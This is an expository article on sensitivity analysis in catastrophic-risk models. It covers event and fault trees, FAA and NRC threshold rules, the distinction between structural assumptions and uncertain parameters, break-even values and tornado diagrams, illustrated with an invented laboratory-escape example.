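# Sensitivity analysis in catastrophic-risk models: structural assumptions and uncertain parameters

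## What catastrophic-risk models are asked to decide

A catastrophic-risk model estimates how often a very harmful event will happen and how much harm it will do. The event may be severe damage to a reactor core, the loss of an airliner, or a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. Sensitivity analysis examines how the model's result changes when one of its inputs changes. An input here means anything the result depends on, whether a number, an equation, or a path to disaster that the model includes or omits.

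British aviation officials used early methods of this kind in the 1960s, when they certified Concorde. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, built its first models of power-plant accidents in the 1970s, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). More recently, researchers have begun to apply the approach to artificial intelligence.

### Frequency, completion and harm

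One of these recent efforts gives the basic recipe in compact form. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three terms:

risk = (how often the chain of events starts) × (probability that the chain runs to its end) × (harm if it does)

Suppose a chain of events starts once in ten years, runs to its end one time in a hundred, and then kills 1,000 people. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000, or an average of one death a year, although almost every year would have no deaths.

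Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare, huge accident with a frequent, small one. A machine that kills one person every year has the same product as the chain just described. They prefer to define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence, and to draw from that list a curve showing the likelihood of damage of any given size or worse. Their objection to the single figure for harm is sound, but it does not apply to the product of the first two factors, which is the frequency of one specified outcome. Many safety limits concern such a frequency, and the amount of harm then enters only through the definition of the outcome.

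Analysts use two standard diagrams to work out the first two factors. An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event, such as the rupture of a pipe connected to the reactor vessel (Lochbaum 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*). At each safeguard the tree splits into one branch where the safeguard works and another where it fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch, adds the results for branches that end in the same outcome, and multiplies the sum by the frequency of the initiating event.

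A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose that cooling fails if both of two pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. If each pump fails one time in 100, and the two fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. If the power supply fails one time in 1,000, cooling fails with a probability of about 0.0011. The analyst enters that probability in the event tree at the branch for emergency cooling. If a pipe ruptures once in 1,000 years, the estimated frequency of core damage by this route is roughly once in 900,000 years. An analyst who forgot the shared power supply would have estimated once in ten million years from the same data on pumps and pipes.

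### Estimates for events without a record

Catastrophes are too rare for a simple count to give their frequency, and some have never happened, so the modeller uses such diagrams to build up the frequency of the whole chain from estimates of its parts. Some parts have a good record, such as pumps, which fail often enough to count. For others, the modeller relies on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues, who have very little data on harm from AI, have experts estimate each quantity under a structured procedure and give a most likely value with an interval around it.

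Modellers use the absence of past catastrophes as evidence of how likely they are. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on how frequent they can be. Kaplan and Garrick apply the same reasoning to accidents that nobody has thought of. In response to a critic's complaint that no finite list of scenarios can cover every way for things to go wrong, they add a category called "other" and assign it a probability based on the fact that nothing in it has yet occurred. This replaces a vague worry with a number that people can debate. But how low the number can go depends on how many years of relevant experience there are, and for a new technology there may be few.

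Analysts make assumptions before they estimate anything. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an NRC manual, illustrates this with a desk telephone. An analyst can define the system as the instrument alone, or include the wall socket, the line to the pole, or the entire network. The right choice depends on the complaint. If the bell is too quiet, the instrument and the house are enough, but static on the line calls for a much wider boundary. Nothing outside the boundary can appear in the answer. Vesely and colleagues also observe that deadlines force most decisions before all the relevant information is available. Because the decision rests on the model, a gross error in the model will lead to a gross error in the decision.

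### When only the side of a limit matters

A regulator deciding whether to approve something often needs to know only whether the model's result is above or below a stated limit. Such a finding is a threshold conclusion.

Aviation has the best-known limit. In August 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), that requires makers of large aircraft to show that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause it. A failure condition is a particular way the aircraft's systems can fail, and it is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the limit at an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Murray and colleagues convert this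 to one catastrophe every 114,155 aircraft-years, which is too rare for any manufacturer to confirm by flying test aircraft.

A large difference between calculated probabilities may not affect the decision. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.4 in a billion differ by a factor of 20, but both are comfortably inside the limit. A much smaller difference can matter near the limit. The guidance still counts a result within a factor of three as "on the order of" one in a billion, so 2 in a billion could pass, but 5 in a billion would not.

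The limit itself rests on assumptions. According to the FAA guidance, British officials in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the design of aircraft systems. That left a total of one in ten million flight hours for all such failures. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, their combined probability would be three times the original total. The FAA defends the figure from experience, holding that it has kept aircraft acceptably safe in service when combined with fail-safe design and engineering judgement. It does not present the figure as a target for the accident rate.

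For the same reason, the FAA does not generally accept a calculation alone as proof. Applicants should identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods. Where they cannot validate an assumption on which acceptance depends, they should build in extra caution or show that "the analysis conclusions are insensitive to that uncertainty". The second option requires a sensitivity analysis showing that the calculated result, even if it varies, stays on the same side of the acceptance threshold.

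Kaplan and Garrick would object to any fixed limit. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a sensible person accepts one only for its benefits, and only if no safer option offers the same benefits. Their argument concerns whether there should be a limit and where it should lie. Once a regulator has set one, whether the model puts the activity on the right side of it is a separate question.

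### The laboratory example

Suppose that a country has about ten laboratories working with viruses that could cause a pandemic if they escaped. Its regulator permits the work as long as it would cause no more than 0.002 pandemics a year, or one in 500 years. The numbers in this laboratory example are invented.

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories | 10 | 8 to 12 |
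| Escapes per laboratory per year | 0.002 | 0.0008 to 0.005 (90% interval) |
| Chance that an escape starts a pandemic | 0.05 | 0.0125 to 0.2 (90% interval) |
| Limit, in pandemics per year | 0.002 | fixed by the regulator |

A 90% interval means that the modeller is 90% confident that the true value lies inside it.

The first factor in the risk formula is the number of laboratories times the escape rate, which gives 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 escapes a year, or one every 50 years. The second is the 0.05 probability that an escape grows into a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives 0.001 pandemics a year, or one every 1,000 years. The calculation omits the third factor, harm, because the limit applies to the frequency of pandemics, regardless of how many people each one kills. The central result is half the limit, so the regulator permits the work.

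The table lists only numbers, but the conclusion also depends on the form of the model, such as the assumption that a laboratory-caused pandemic can start only with an escape from one of these laboratories. Such choices of form are structural assumptions, as distinct from uncertain parameters like the escape rate.

### Chance, ignorance and the width of the result

The future could depart from the central estimate for two reasons. The first is randomness in the world, which specialists call aleatory uncertainty. Even if everyone knew that escapes happen at exactly 0.02 a year, nobody could predict when the next one would happen. If escapes are independent and happen at a steady rate, there is about an 18% chance of at least one in any given decade. The second reason is lack of knowledge, which specialists call epistemic uncertainty. The true rate might be less than half the central value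 or more than twice it, and better records would help to estimate it.

Kaplan and Garrick use *frequency* for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, which is a property of the world, and *probability* for a measure of a state of knowledge. Someone about to toss a bent coin 10,000 times does not know what fraction will come up heads, and can express that ignorance as a probability curve over the possible fractions. The intervals in the laboratory example express the same kind of ignorance. The regulator's limit applies to a frequency, pandemics per year, so it already allows for randomness. The verdict is in doubt because the frequency is unknown.

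Waiting will not remove that doubt quickly. If the true frequency is 0.001 pandemics a year, which is within the limit, the chance of a century without a pandemic is about 90%. If it is 0.004, twice the limit, the chance is about 67%. A century without a pandemic would favour the lower frequency only slightly, by a ratio of about 1.35 to 1.

Uncertainty analysis estimates how widely the result could vary, given what the modeller does not know about the inputs. The usual technique is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. In the laboratory example, the model yields 0.00008 pandemics a year with every input at the low end of its range and 0.012 with every input at the high end, so the stated ranges allow results on both sides of the limit. Most simulated results would lie well inside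 these outer bounds, because both extremes require several inputs to be off in the same direction at once.

Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for the width of the range of results. Changing the number of laboratories from 8 to 12, with the other values at their centres, moves the result only from 0.0008 to 0.0012, so this input explains little of the width and cannot change the decision by itself within its range. An input can also move the result a great deal without affecting the decision. If the regulator had set the limit at 0.05, the entire range from 0.00008 to 0.012 would lie below it, and no value in the table could change the decision. An input matters to the regulator if some credible alternative to it would put the result on the other side of the limit. For a parameter, one can calculate the value at which this happens, called its break-even value.

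The NRC gives three reasons why model results are uncertain: reality is more complex than any model, analysts have imperfect information, and chance plays a part. Only the first two can make the regulator's verdict wrong. If one of the ten laboratories caused a pandemic next year, Vesely and colleagues would call the permit a bad decision in retrospect. The decision could still have been correct on the information available at the time, because a frequency of one in 1,000 years does not rule out a pandemic next year. The verdict is wrong if the work causes pandemics more often than 0.002 times a year, whether or not one occurs while the laboratories are open. What would have to be different in the model's numbers or form for the frequency to exceed that limit?

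## Telling structural assumptions from uncertain parameters

The laboratories would exceed the regulator's limit if some of the model's numbers were too low, or if the model had the wrong form. Analysts can vary a number across its range and see how the result changes, but to test the form they have to write a different model. They therefore need to know which inputs are uncertain parameters and which are structural assumptions.

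Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a dose-response function, which gives the expected harm from a given dose of a toxic substance. If a model uses a straight line for this function, the slope is an uncertain parameter and the straight-line shape is a structural assumption. Someone could measure the slope precisely at high doses and still be badly wrong about low ones, because the true curve might stay flat up to some threshold.

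Most inputs are harder to sort than this, and specialists disagree on the categories. In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) reviewed schemes for classifying uncertainty from engineering, ecology, healthcare and other fields, and reported that no unified scheme exists. One group of ecologists classifies natural randomness as a lack of knowledge, arguing that processes look random only because nobody has enough information about them.

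### What the main classifications are for

The NRC's scheme tells analysts how to treat each kind of uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, set it out for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the reactor models that analysts build from event trees and fault trees. They divide lack of knowledge into three types:

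- Parameter uncertainty concerns the values that go into the model, such as how often a component fails.
- Model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent some part of the plant in several ways, and no way is clearly more correct than the others.
- Completeness uncertainty comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out, whether or not the analysts know about them.

The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017), which teaches this guidance, gives an example of each type of uncertainty. Its example of parameter uncertainty is the frequency of very large earthquakes, because there have been too few to give a reliable estimate. For model uncertainty, it compares MELCOR and MAAP, two computer codes that simulate how a reactor core melts but differ on matters such as how far solid debris can block a flow path. Both perform well against the available data, and few data exist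 that could show which is right. The example of completeness uncertainty is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid severely degraded the head of the reactor vessel.

Davis-Besse is harder to classify than the other two examples. It belongs under completeness because analysts who have not identified every condition a material will be exposed to can miss a way for it to degrade. But the NRC adds that, in some boric acid leaks, people knew about the leak and underestimated the corrosion rate because they had made wrong assumptions about the leak and its surroundings. Someone checking only the model's numbers would have treated the corrosion rate as a parameter error and looked for better measurements, when the fault lay in the assumptions used to estimate it.

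Analysts give an uncertain parameter a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation. For model uncertainty, they usually adopt one approach and check whether a credible alternative would change the assessment. If they know of an omission, they can extend the model, or show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that the missing item is too small to matter. No calculation can deal with causes nobody has thought of, so for those Drouin and colleagues rely on safety margins, monitoring and extra layers of protection.

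Morgan and Henrion also divide quantities by type, and Yoe (1996) uses the same types in *An Introduction to Risk and Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Environmental Investments*, a report for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Empirical quantities are measurable properties of the world, such as the escape rate in the laboratory example. Defined constants, such as the number of months in a year, are certain. Decision variables are under the decision-maker's control, value parameters express preferences, and model domain parameters fix what the model covers, such as which country and which years. This list helps an analyst decide where a probability makes sense, because only empirical quantities, of the five types, are unknown facts about the world.

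Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) wrote *Defining Uncertainty* to give analysts and policymakers a common language and help them see where further research would be useful. They describe each uncertainty by its location, level and nature. Location is the part of the model that is uncertain: its boundaries, its structure, the data and outside forces that drive it, or its parameters. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, has a similar list of locations in its guidance. Level ranges from uncertainty that statistics can describe, through scenarios to which nobody can assign a probability, to total ignorance. Nature is whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or lack of knowledge.

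The location of an uncertainty does not determine its level, though people often assume that parameters always have probabilities and structures never do. Walker and colleagues allow for statistical uncertainty about a model's structure if someone can characterise the error statistically. A parameter may also be so poorly understood that any distribution for it would be a guess. Walker and colleagues warn that an analyst who considers only statistical uncertainty is assuming that the model's equations are reasonably good.

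### Why a value choice should not have a probability

Some inputs have no true value that measurement could reveal. The discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit or harm counts than a present one, includes one such input, the rate of pure time preference. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), a consultancy's review of the discount rate that governments use, describes it as the relative weight on the welfare of people alive now versus people alive in the future. At a rate of zero, both count equally, while at 1% a year, a death a century from now counts for about 37% of a death today.

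*Types of Uncertainty* (Bradley and Drechsler, 2013) separates ethical uncertainty, where someone cannot say precisely how good or bad an outcome is, from the empirical uncertainty that probabilities usually measure. But an analyst can still enter a distribution for a value choice into a simulation program, and the result will look like any other.

Suppose the regulator's limit is 0.002 pandemics a year and critics want 0.0005. The central estimate for the ten laboratories is 0.001, so the analyst should report that the work meets the regulator's limit but not the critics', and leave the choice of limit to those with the authority to make it. An analyst who gave each limit a probability of 50% could report a 50% chance that the laboratories are acceptable, but perfect knowledge of the laboratories would not change that figure, because it reflects a disagreement about what to tolerate. Averaging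 the two limits is no better, because the laboratories would then pass under a limit of 0.00125, which nobody proposed.

A single number can mix values with facts. Government discount rates commonly include a forecast of economic growth, which is empirical and can have a distribution, so the analyst should separate the forecast from the value judgment. An analyst can also sensibly assign a probability to which limit parliament will adopt next year, because that is a question of fact. Some moral philosophers assign probabilities to ethical views to guide someone torn between them, but such a probability expresses one person's confidence, and an analyst has no standing to supply it on the public's behalf.

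### A procedure for sorting inputs

Three questions are enough to sort most inputs:

1. Does the input have a true value that someone could, in principle, measure?
2. Can it vary without anyone rewriting the equations?
3. Would an alternative add or remove a pathway to harm?

For an assumption that is not a number, a "true value" means a true answer, such as whether escapes happen independently. An input with no true value is a choice, and it is also a structural assumption if it fixes the model's scope. An input with a true value is an uncertain parameter if it can vary within the existing equations without changing the pathways. Otherwise, it is a structural assumption.

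The table applies these questions to the laboratory example, including assumptions that its list of numbers does not mention.

| Input | True value? | Varies within the equations? | Alternative changes the pathways? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain parameter |
| Escapes per laboratory per year | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain parameter |
| Chance that an escape starts a pandemic | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain parameter |
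| Limit of 0.002 a year | No | | | Value choice |
| Every pandemic counts the same, however many it kills | No | | | Value choice |
| Only laboratories in this country count | No | No | Yes | Structural assumption (scope) |
| Escapes happen independently of one another | Yes | No | No | Structural assumption |
| Leakier laboratories do not hold more dangerous viruses | Yes | No | No | Structural assumption |
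| The escape rate is constant over time | Yes | No | No | Structural assumption |
| Escapes rise in proportion to the number of laboratories | Yes | No | No | Structural assumption |
| Nobody steals a virus | Yes | No | Yes | Structural assumption (known omission) |

An input's class can depend on who is using the model. The number of laboratories is an uncertain parameter for a regulator with a poor inventory. But if the regulator issues the licences and could cap them, the number is a decision variable, and the regulator would want to see the result for each possible cap.

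The table has two assumptions about independence because they affect the verdict differently. Suppose a faulty batch of air filters caused escapes at several laboratories in the same month. As long as escapes still averaged 0.02 a year, pandemics would still average close to 0.001 a year. The clustering would change the chance of an escape in a given decade, but the limit does not apply to that chance.

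It is more serious if the laboratories with more escapes also hold the more dangerous viruses. Suppose two of the laboratories each have 0.008 escapes a year and hold viruses with a 20% chance of starting a pandemic. The other eight each have 0.0005 escapes a year, and their viruses have a 1.25% chance. The average escape rate is still 0.002 and the average chance is still 0.05, as in the regulator's table. But the two dangerous laboratories alone would cause 2 × 0.008 × 0.2 = 0.0032 pandemics a year, which is over the limit. The regulator's model leaves this out because it multiplies the average escape rate by the average chance. Drouin and colleagues do not generally count such a simplification as model uncertainty, since the analyst could add the missing detail. They do recognise that it can influence a decision. Here it would reverse the decision, so it belongs on the list.

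The assumption of a constant escape rate matters if the regulator grants a long permit. If the rate rose by 10% a year, perhaps because the laboratories were ageing, the central estimate would exceed the limit within eight years.

The table cannot have a row for causes nobody has thought of. Bradley and Drechsler call this state space uncertainty, which arises when someone is unsure how to list all the possibilities. Kaplan and Garrick use an "other" category to assign such causes a probability without identifying them.

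### Switches, zeros and exponents

A computer program can make a structural assumption, such as how many pumps a reactor needs, look like a parameter. The earlier calculation for a reactor with two cooling pumps and a shared power supply relied on one pump being enough. Drouin and colleagues mention uncertainty about whether a system needs one pump or two in a particular accident. If the reactor needs both, the failure of either one stops the cooling. The probability of losing cooling then rises from about 0.0011 to about 0.021, and core damage by this route happens once in 48,000 years instead of once in 900,000.

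The choice between needing one pump and needing two is a structural assumption, because needing two adds two pathways to core damage, one through each pump failing alone. This holds even if a programmer codes the choice as a switch, with 0 for one pump and 1 for two, so that the program can run either way without new equations. Values between 0 and 1 have no meaning, because the number of pumps needed must be whole. An analyst could still give each setting a probability of 50%, if engineers can defend that figure, and the average failure probability would be about 0.011. But a regulator who sees only the average will not learn that the two settings give results 19 times apart, or that an engineering study of the cooling system might determine which setting is right.

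Setting a rate to zero can disguise an omission. If a modeller adds a term for theft to the laboratory equation but sets the theft rate to zero, theft appears among the model's parameters, but the result is the same as if the modeller had left it out. Unless there is evidence that thefts cannot happen, the zero is an omission. Suppose someone steals a virus once in 250 years, and a stolen virus starts a pandemic 30% of the time. Theft would then add 0.0012 pandemics a year and bring the total to 0.0022, above the limit, even with every number in the regulator's table at its central value. Once the modeller gives the theft rate a range based on some evidence, the model includes the pathway and the rate is an ordinary uncertain parameter.

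An exponent can turn a question about form into a question about a number. The laboratory model assumes that escapes rise in proportion to the number of laboratories, N. They might rise faster if, for example, more laboratories meant more exchanges of samples between them. A more general equation covers both possibilities:

escapes per year = c × N^k

With k = 1 and c = 0.002, this is the original model. The modeller can now give k a range, and someone could estimate it by comparing countries with different numbers of laboratories, so k is an uncertain parameter by the sorting questions. The structural assumption is now the choice of equation. Whatever the value of k, the equation cannot represent a jump in the escape rate when the country runs out of trained inspectors.

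A modeller who changes k also has to re-estimate c. If c came from the records of the ten existing laboratories, which together have 0.02 escapes a year, then with k = 1.5 it has to fall to about 0.00063 to match those records, and the estimate for ten laboratories stays at 0.001 pandemics a year. The two versions give different estimates only when the number of laboratories changes. For 20 laboratories, the original model gives 0.002 pandemics a year, just within the limit, while the version with k = 1.5 gives about 0.0028. Bensi and colleagues note that parameter uncertainty is generally conditional on a specific model. Here, the best estimate of c depends on k, so an interval for c that assumes k = 1 would be wrong for any other value of k.

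Adding parameters in this way can make their values harder to estimate. Walker and colleagues observe that a simple model with few parameters may fit past records poorly, in which case doubts about its structure are likely to dominate. A complicated model may fit the records very well because the modeller can adjust many values, but doubts about the parameters may dominate if the records hold too little information to fix those values. With only ten laboratories and hardly any escapes, a modeller could not estimate c and k separately.

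### Why the NRC keeps the distinction

Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that, to the extent that changing a parameter subtly changes the form of the model, it can be argued that "no precise distinction exists" between parameter and model uncertainty. They also classify omissions somewhat inconsistently. In one passage they treat leaving out an initiating event or a hazard as a source of model uncertainty, and in another they treat missing contributors as completeness uncertainty.

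Analysts separate parameter uncertainty from model and completeness uncertainty because the methods for the first are fairly mature, while those for the other two are less formal. Analysts can nearly always describe what they know about a failure rate with a probability distribution. For model uncertainty, they could include several alternative models and weight each by its credibility, as the NRC did in a 1990 study of reactor risk, but they usually don't. Some standard tools also stop working when the model's structure is uncertain. For example, an analyst can calculate how much the risk depends on a given pump's failure probability, but that calculation doesn't show how the risk would change with a different fault tree.

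The distinction is therefore useful even though the boundary is blurred. In an unclear case such as the exponent k, an analyst can treat the input both ways, giving k a range and also trying an equation outside the family. The analyst should not skip testing an input because of how it is labeled. An assumption can also go untested because experts agree that it needs no test.

### Consensus models

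Drouin and colleagues let an analyst avoid most of the work on a model uncertainty by using a consensus model, which has a published, peer-reviewed basis and has been widely adopted by an appropriate group of stakeholders. The Poisson model is a consensus model that treats initiating events as independent and equally likely at any time. The laboratory example makes the same assumption about escapes. An analyst who uses a consensus model need not consider alternative models, but still has to deal with the uncertainty in its parameters.

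This rule makes sense because a reactor model contains so many modelling choices that few applications would ever finish if every applicant had to defend all of them from scratch. For regulatory decisions, though, the rule covers only models that the NRC has used or accepted for the specific application, because an approximation that is harmless in one application may not be in another. Drouin and colleagues also warn that many consensus models are somewhat pessimistic, and that pessimism about one part of the plant can hide other contributors to risk that matter to the decision.

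But agreement among experts supports a model only to the extent that they reached it independently. Experts who learned from the same textbooks and fitted their models to the same few experiments may make the same mistake. When an issue has two consensus models, Drouin and colleagues require them to give similar results. This can reveal an error in one model but not an error common to both. For example, two teams could study the ten laboratories separately, each multiply the average escape rate by the average chance of a pandemic, and agree on 0.001 a year. If the leakiest laboratories held the most dangerous viruses, both teams would be wrong by a factor of more than three.

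The definition of "credible" raises a similar difficulty. Drouin and colleagues call an approach credible if it has a sound technical basis that people with knowledge and experience of the issue would broadly accept. Experts who share a mistaken assumption may therefore also decide which alternatives are worth testing. This standard excludes frivolous objections, but it can also exclude a correct one that the field has not yet accepted.

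Analysts thus have good reason to start with a widely accepted model, but its acceptance is a weaker reason to stop looking for alternatives. The Poisson model has long been used in reactor studies, yet Drouin and colleagues themselves caution that it may not suit every situation. If a moderate departure from an accepted assumption would put the result over the limit, the analyst should show the regulator that result too.

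### What goes wrong when an input is in the wrong class

Suppose a modeller knows about the theft route but does not want to add it to the model. To allow for theft, the modeller instead raises the top of the range for the escape rate from 0.005 to 0.01. This treats a missing pathway as if it were doubt about a parameter. The laboratories then improve their record-keeping, and after some years the data support a range of 0.001 to 0.003. When the modeller narrows the range to match, the allowance for theft disappears, although nobody has learned anything about theft.

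Yoe's report rates the quality of wildlife habitat by combining several measurements in a formula. In a worked example, some of the ratings were extremely sensitive to the model's structure. An analyst who varied only the measurements would have missed this, and might have recommended more fieldwork even though the greater uncertainty was in how to combine the measurements.

The opposite mistake is to treat an uncertain parameter as part of the model's fixed form. Suppose the laboratory modeller calls the 5% chance that an escape starts a pandemic a "modelling assumption" and holds it constant in every run. The model's highest result then falls from 0.012 pandemics a year, six times the limit, to 0.003, one and a half times the limit, only because the modeller has stopped varying a poorly known number. The label might also lead someone to commission a rival model when data on how earlier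 escapes had spread would have been more useful.

Officials can also mistake a factual question for a value judgement. If they decide that the chance of a pandemic is "a matter of judgement" and therefore theirs to set, they can choose a figure that produces the verdict they want. The evidence is poor and any estimate will involve judgement, but there is still a true figure. If the officials' figure is too low, the laboratories will cause more pandemics than the regulator meant to allow.

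## Finding the value at which one input reverses the conclusion

A direct way to test an uncertain parameter is to find how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. US agencies do this when they cannot quantify the benefits of a proposed rule. They work out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the rule, then judge whether benefits of that size are plausible. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, reports that the practice is widespread but doubts that it deserves the trust some supporters place in it.

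For a catastrophic-risk model, the analysis has three steps:

1. Hold every other input at its central value.
2. Solve for the value of the chosen input that puts the result exactly on the limit. This is the break-even value.
3. Ask whether any credible evidence supports a value that far from the central one.

In the laboratory example, where the limit is 0.002 pandemics a year, the analyst finds the break-even escape rate r by solving 10 × r × 0.05 = 0.002, which gives r = 0.004. The same method gives the break-even values of the other two inputs.

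| Input | Central value | Break-even value | Range | Key input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories | 10 | 20 | 8 to 12 | No |
| Escapes per laboratory per year | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0008 to 0.005 | Yes |
| Chance that an escape starts a pandemic | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0125 to 0.2 | Yes |

The model multiplies the three inputs and the central result is half the limit, so each input's break-even value is double its central value. Some of these break-even values are easier to rule out than others. A regulator can rule out 20 laboratories by counting them, but an escape rate of 0.004 is much harder to rule out. At that rate, the ten laboratories would average one escape every 25 years instead of every 50, and 30 years without an escape would be only about 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

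The break-even value also shows which disagreements affect the conclusion. If three experts agree on every other input but put the chance of a pandemic at 3%, 8% and 15%, the first two should accept the permit and the third should not.

### Reading a tornado diagram against the limit

Analysts often present one-at-a-time results as a tornado diagram. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) explains how to draw one. For each input, the analyst calculates the result at a low and a high value and draws a horizontal bar between the two results. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, and a vertical line marks the base result.

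In the laboratory example, the top bar is for the chance of a pandemic and runs from 0.00025 to 0.004 pandemics a year. The bar for the escape rate is next, running from 0.0004 to 0.0025, and the bar for the number of laboratories is last, running from 0.0008 to 0.0012. To use the diagram for a threshold conclusion, the analyst adds a second vertical line at the limit of 0.002, which only the top two bars cross.

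Whether an input is key depends on the limit, not just on the length of the input's bar. If the limit were 0.0011, the break-even number of laboratories would be 11, which is inside the range, so the input with the shortest bar would also be key.

Each bar should span the input's own range. Some analysts instead change every input by the same fraction, as in a worked example in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), which raises each factor by 10%. In the laboratory model, a 10% increase in any of the three inputs raises the result by 10%, so this method would give the same rank to a number the regulator can count and one that nobody knows well.

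Even then, the bar shows only the results at its two ends. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) notes that tornado diagrams cannot reveal nonlinear relationships. If the result rises and then falls as an input increases, both ends of the bar could lie below the limit while an input value between the two extremes gives a result above it. A spider diagram, which plots the result as a line over a series of changes to the input, would show the result crossing the limit.

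### Making an event certain

Analysts cannot study the evidence for every failure probability in a reactor model. Drouin and colleagues therefore recommend a quick screening test that needs no evidence about the event at all. The analyst assumes that the event is certain to happen, runs the model again, and compares the new result with the old one:

risk achievement worth = core damage frequency with the event certain ÷ base core damage frequency

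The analyst then calculates the largest ratio that the limit allows:

largest acceptable ratio = limit ÷ base core damage frequency

In Drouin and colleagues' example, the base core damage frequency is 3.0 in 100,000 a year and the limit is 5.0 in 100,000, so the largest acceptable ratio is 5.0 ÷ 3.0, or about 1.7.

Suppose that one valve in this reactor has a failure probability of 0.001, and that making its failure certain raises the core damage frequency to 4.0 in 100,000. The ratio is 1.3, and the result is still within the limit. Since no probability can exceed 1, an error in the valve's failure probability cannot reverse the conclusion by itself, however poor the data are. The analyst can therefore set the valve aside, although such an error could still reverse the conclusion in combination with another one.

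Suppose that a second valve has the same failure probability, 0.001, but that accidents involving its failure contribute 0.1 in 100,000 to the base frequency of 3.0 in 100,000. Making that failure certain would multiply the contribution by 1,000 and raise the core damage frequency to about 103 in 100,000. The ratio is about 34, far above 1.7, so some failure probability between 0.001 and 1 would put the result on the limit. The analyst has to find that probability and examine the evidence before calling the valve a key input, because nobody believes that it is certain to fail.

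Drouin and colleagues call the break-even value the "transitional" probability. For the second valve it is 0.021, 21 times the estimate. If a realistic reading of the data, operating experience or research supports a value that high, the valve is key. If not, the analyst can argue that no credible model would produce one.

The screening test works because a probability cannot exceed 1. In the laboratory example, assuming that every escape causes a pandemic gives 0.02 pandemics a year, which is 20 times the base result. The largest acceptable ratio is 2, so the analyst would go on to calculate the break-even probability, which is 0.1. But the escape rate is a frequency with no natural maximum, so the analyst has to start with its break-even value.

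Reinert (2005), in *Including model uncertainty in risk-informed decision-making*, applied this approach to a licence change that a nuclear plant had already proposed. The screening test flagged 20 events, four of which involved model uncertainties that earlier literature had identified as generally important. For three of those four, the probability would have to be 100 to 10,000 times the modelled value to affect the decision. Reinert concluded that the decision was fairly insensitive to these events, but noted that more detailed analysis was needed to determine whether such high probabilities were reasonable.

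Checking the flagged events against the literature kept the work manageable, but it could exclude any event whose problem nobody had yet written about. Reinert also warns that the method does not suit uncertainties that change the model's structure.

### Events that share an assumption

One mistaken assumption can affect several probabilities at once. In the reactor with two cooling pumps and a shared power supply, a pipe ruptures once in 1,000 years and core damage by this route happens about once in 900,000 years. If the limit for this route is once in 50,000 years, core damage could become about 18 times as frequent before exceeding it. Even if one pump is certain to fail, core damage happens about once in 91,000 years, which is about 10 times as often. The same is true of the other pump, so an analyst who tests them separately would find that neither pump's failure probability can reverse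 the conclusion.

But suppose both estimates assume that the pumps keep running in a hot room. If they do not, both fail together, cooling is lost after every rupture, and core damage happens once in 1,000 years. The ratio is then about 900, whereas adding the two separate ratios gives only 20. Drouin and colleagues therefore require the analyst to set every event in such a group to 1 at the same time and rerun the whole model.

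EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), the electricity industry's companion to the NRC guidance, recommends changing certain groups of inputs together in every reactor model. In one test, the analyst raises all the human-error probabilities to the top of their ranges at once. In another, the analyst does the same for the probabilities of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components.

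Analysts can also group inputs because they affect the same safety function. Many emergency diesel generators need battery power to start, so operators must repair a failed one before the batteries run down. The chance of a successful repair therefore depends partly on how long the batteries last. Drouin and colleagues advise testing the repair chance and battery life together, because their combined effect may be greater than the sum of their separate effects. EPRI expects some errors to cancel out when analysts combine uncertainties, but only if the base model is realistic and has no significant bias.

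### How far the result is from the limit

If the base result is far below the limit, few inputs can have credible values that reach it. NRC staff accordingly ask for more justification as the result approaches the limit. Drouin and colleagues describe four regimes, based on the mean result:

| Regime | Mean result | Usual response of NRC staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the limit by about a factor of ten or more | Accept a qualitative argument that uncertainty does not affect the decision; no audit |
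| 2 | Within about a factor of ten, but not close enough to challenge the limit | Examine the model's peer review more closely; audit unlikely |
| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above the limit | Expect extra safeguards; audit likely |
| 4 | Clearly above the limit | Reject, unless the proposal lowers the plant's overall risk |

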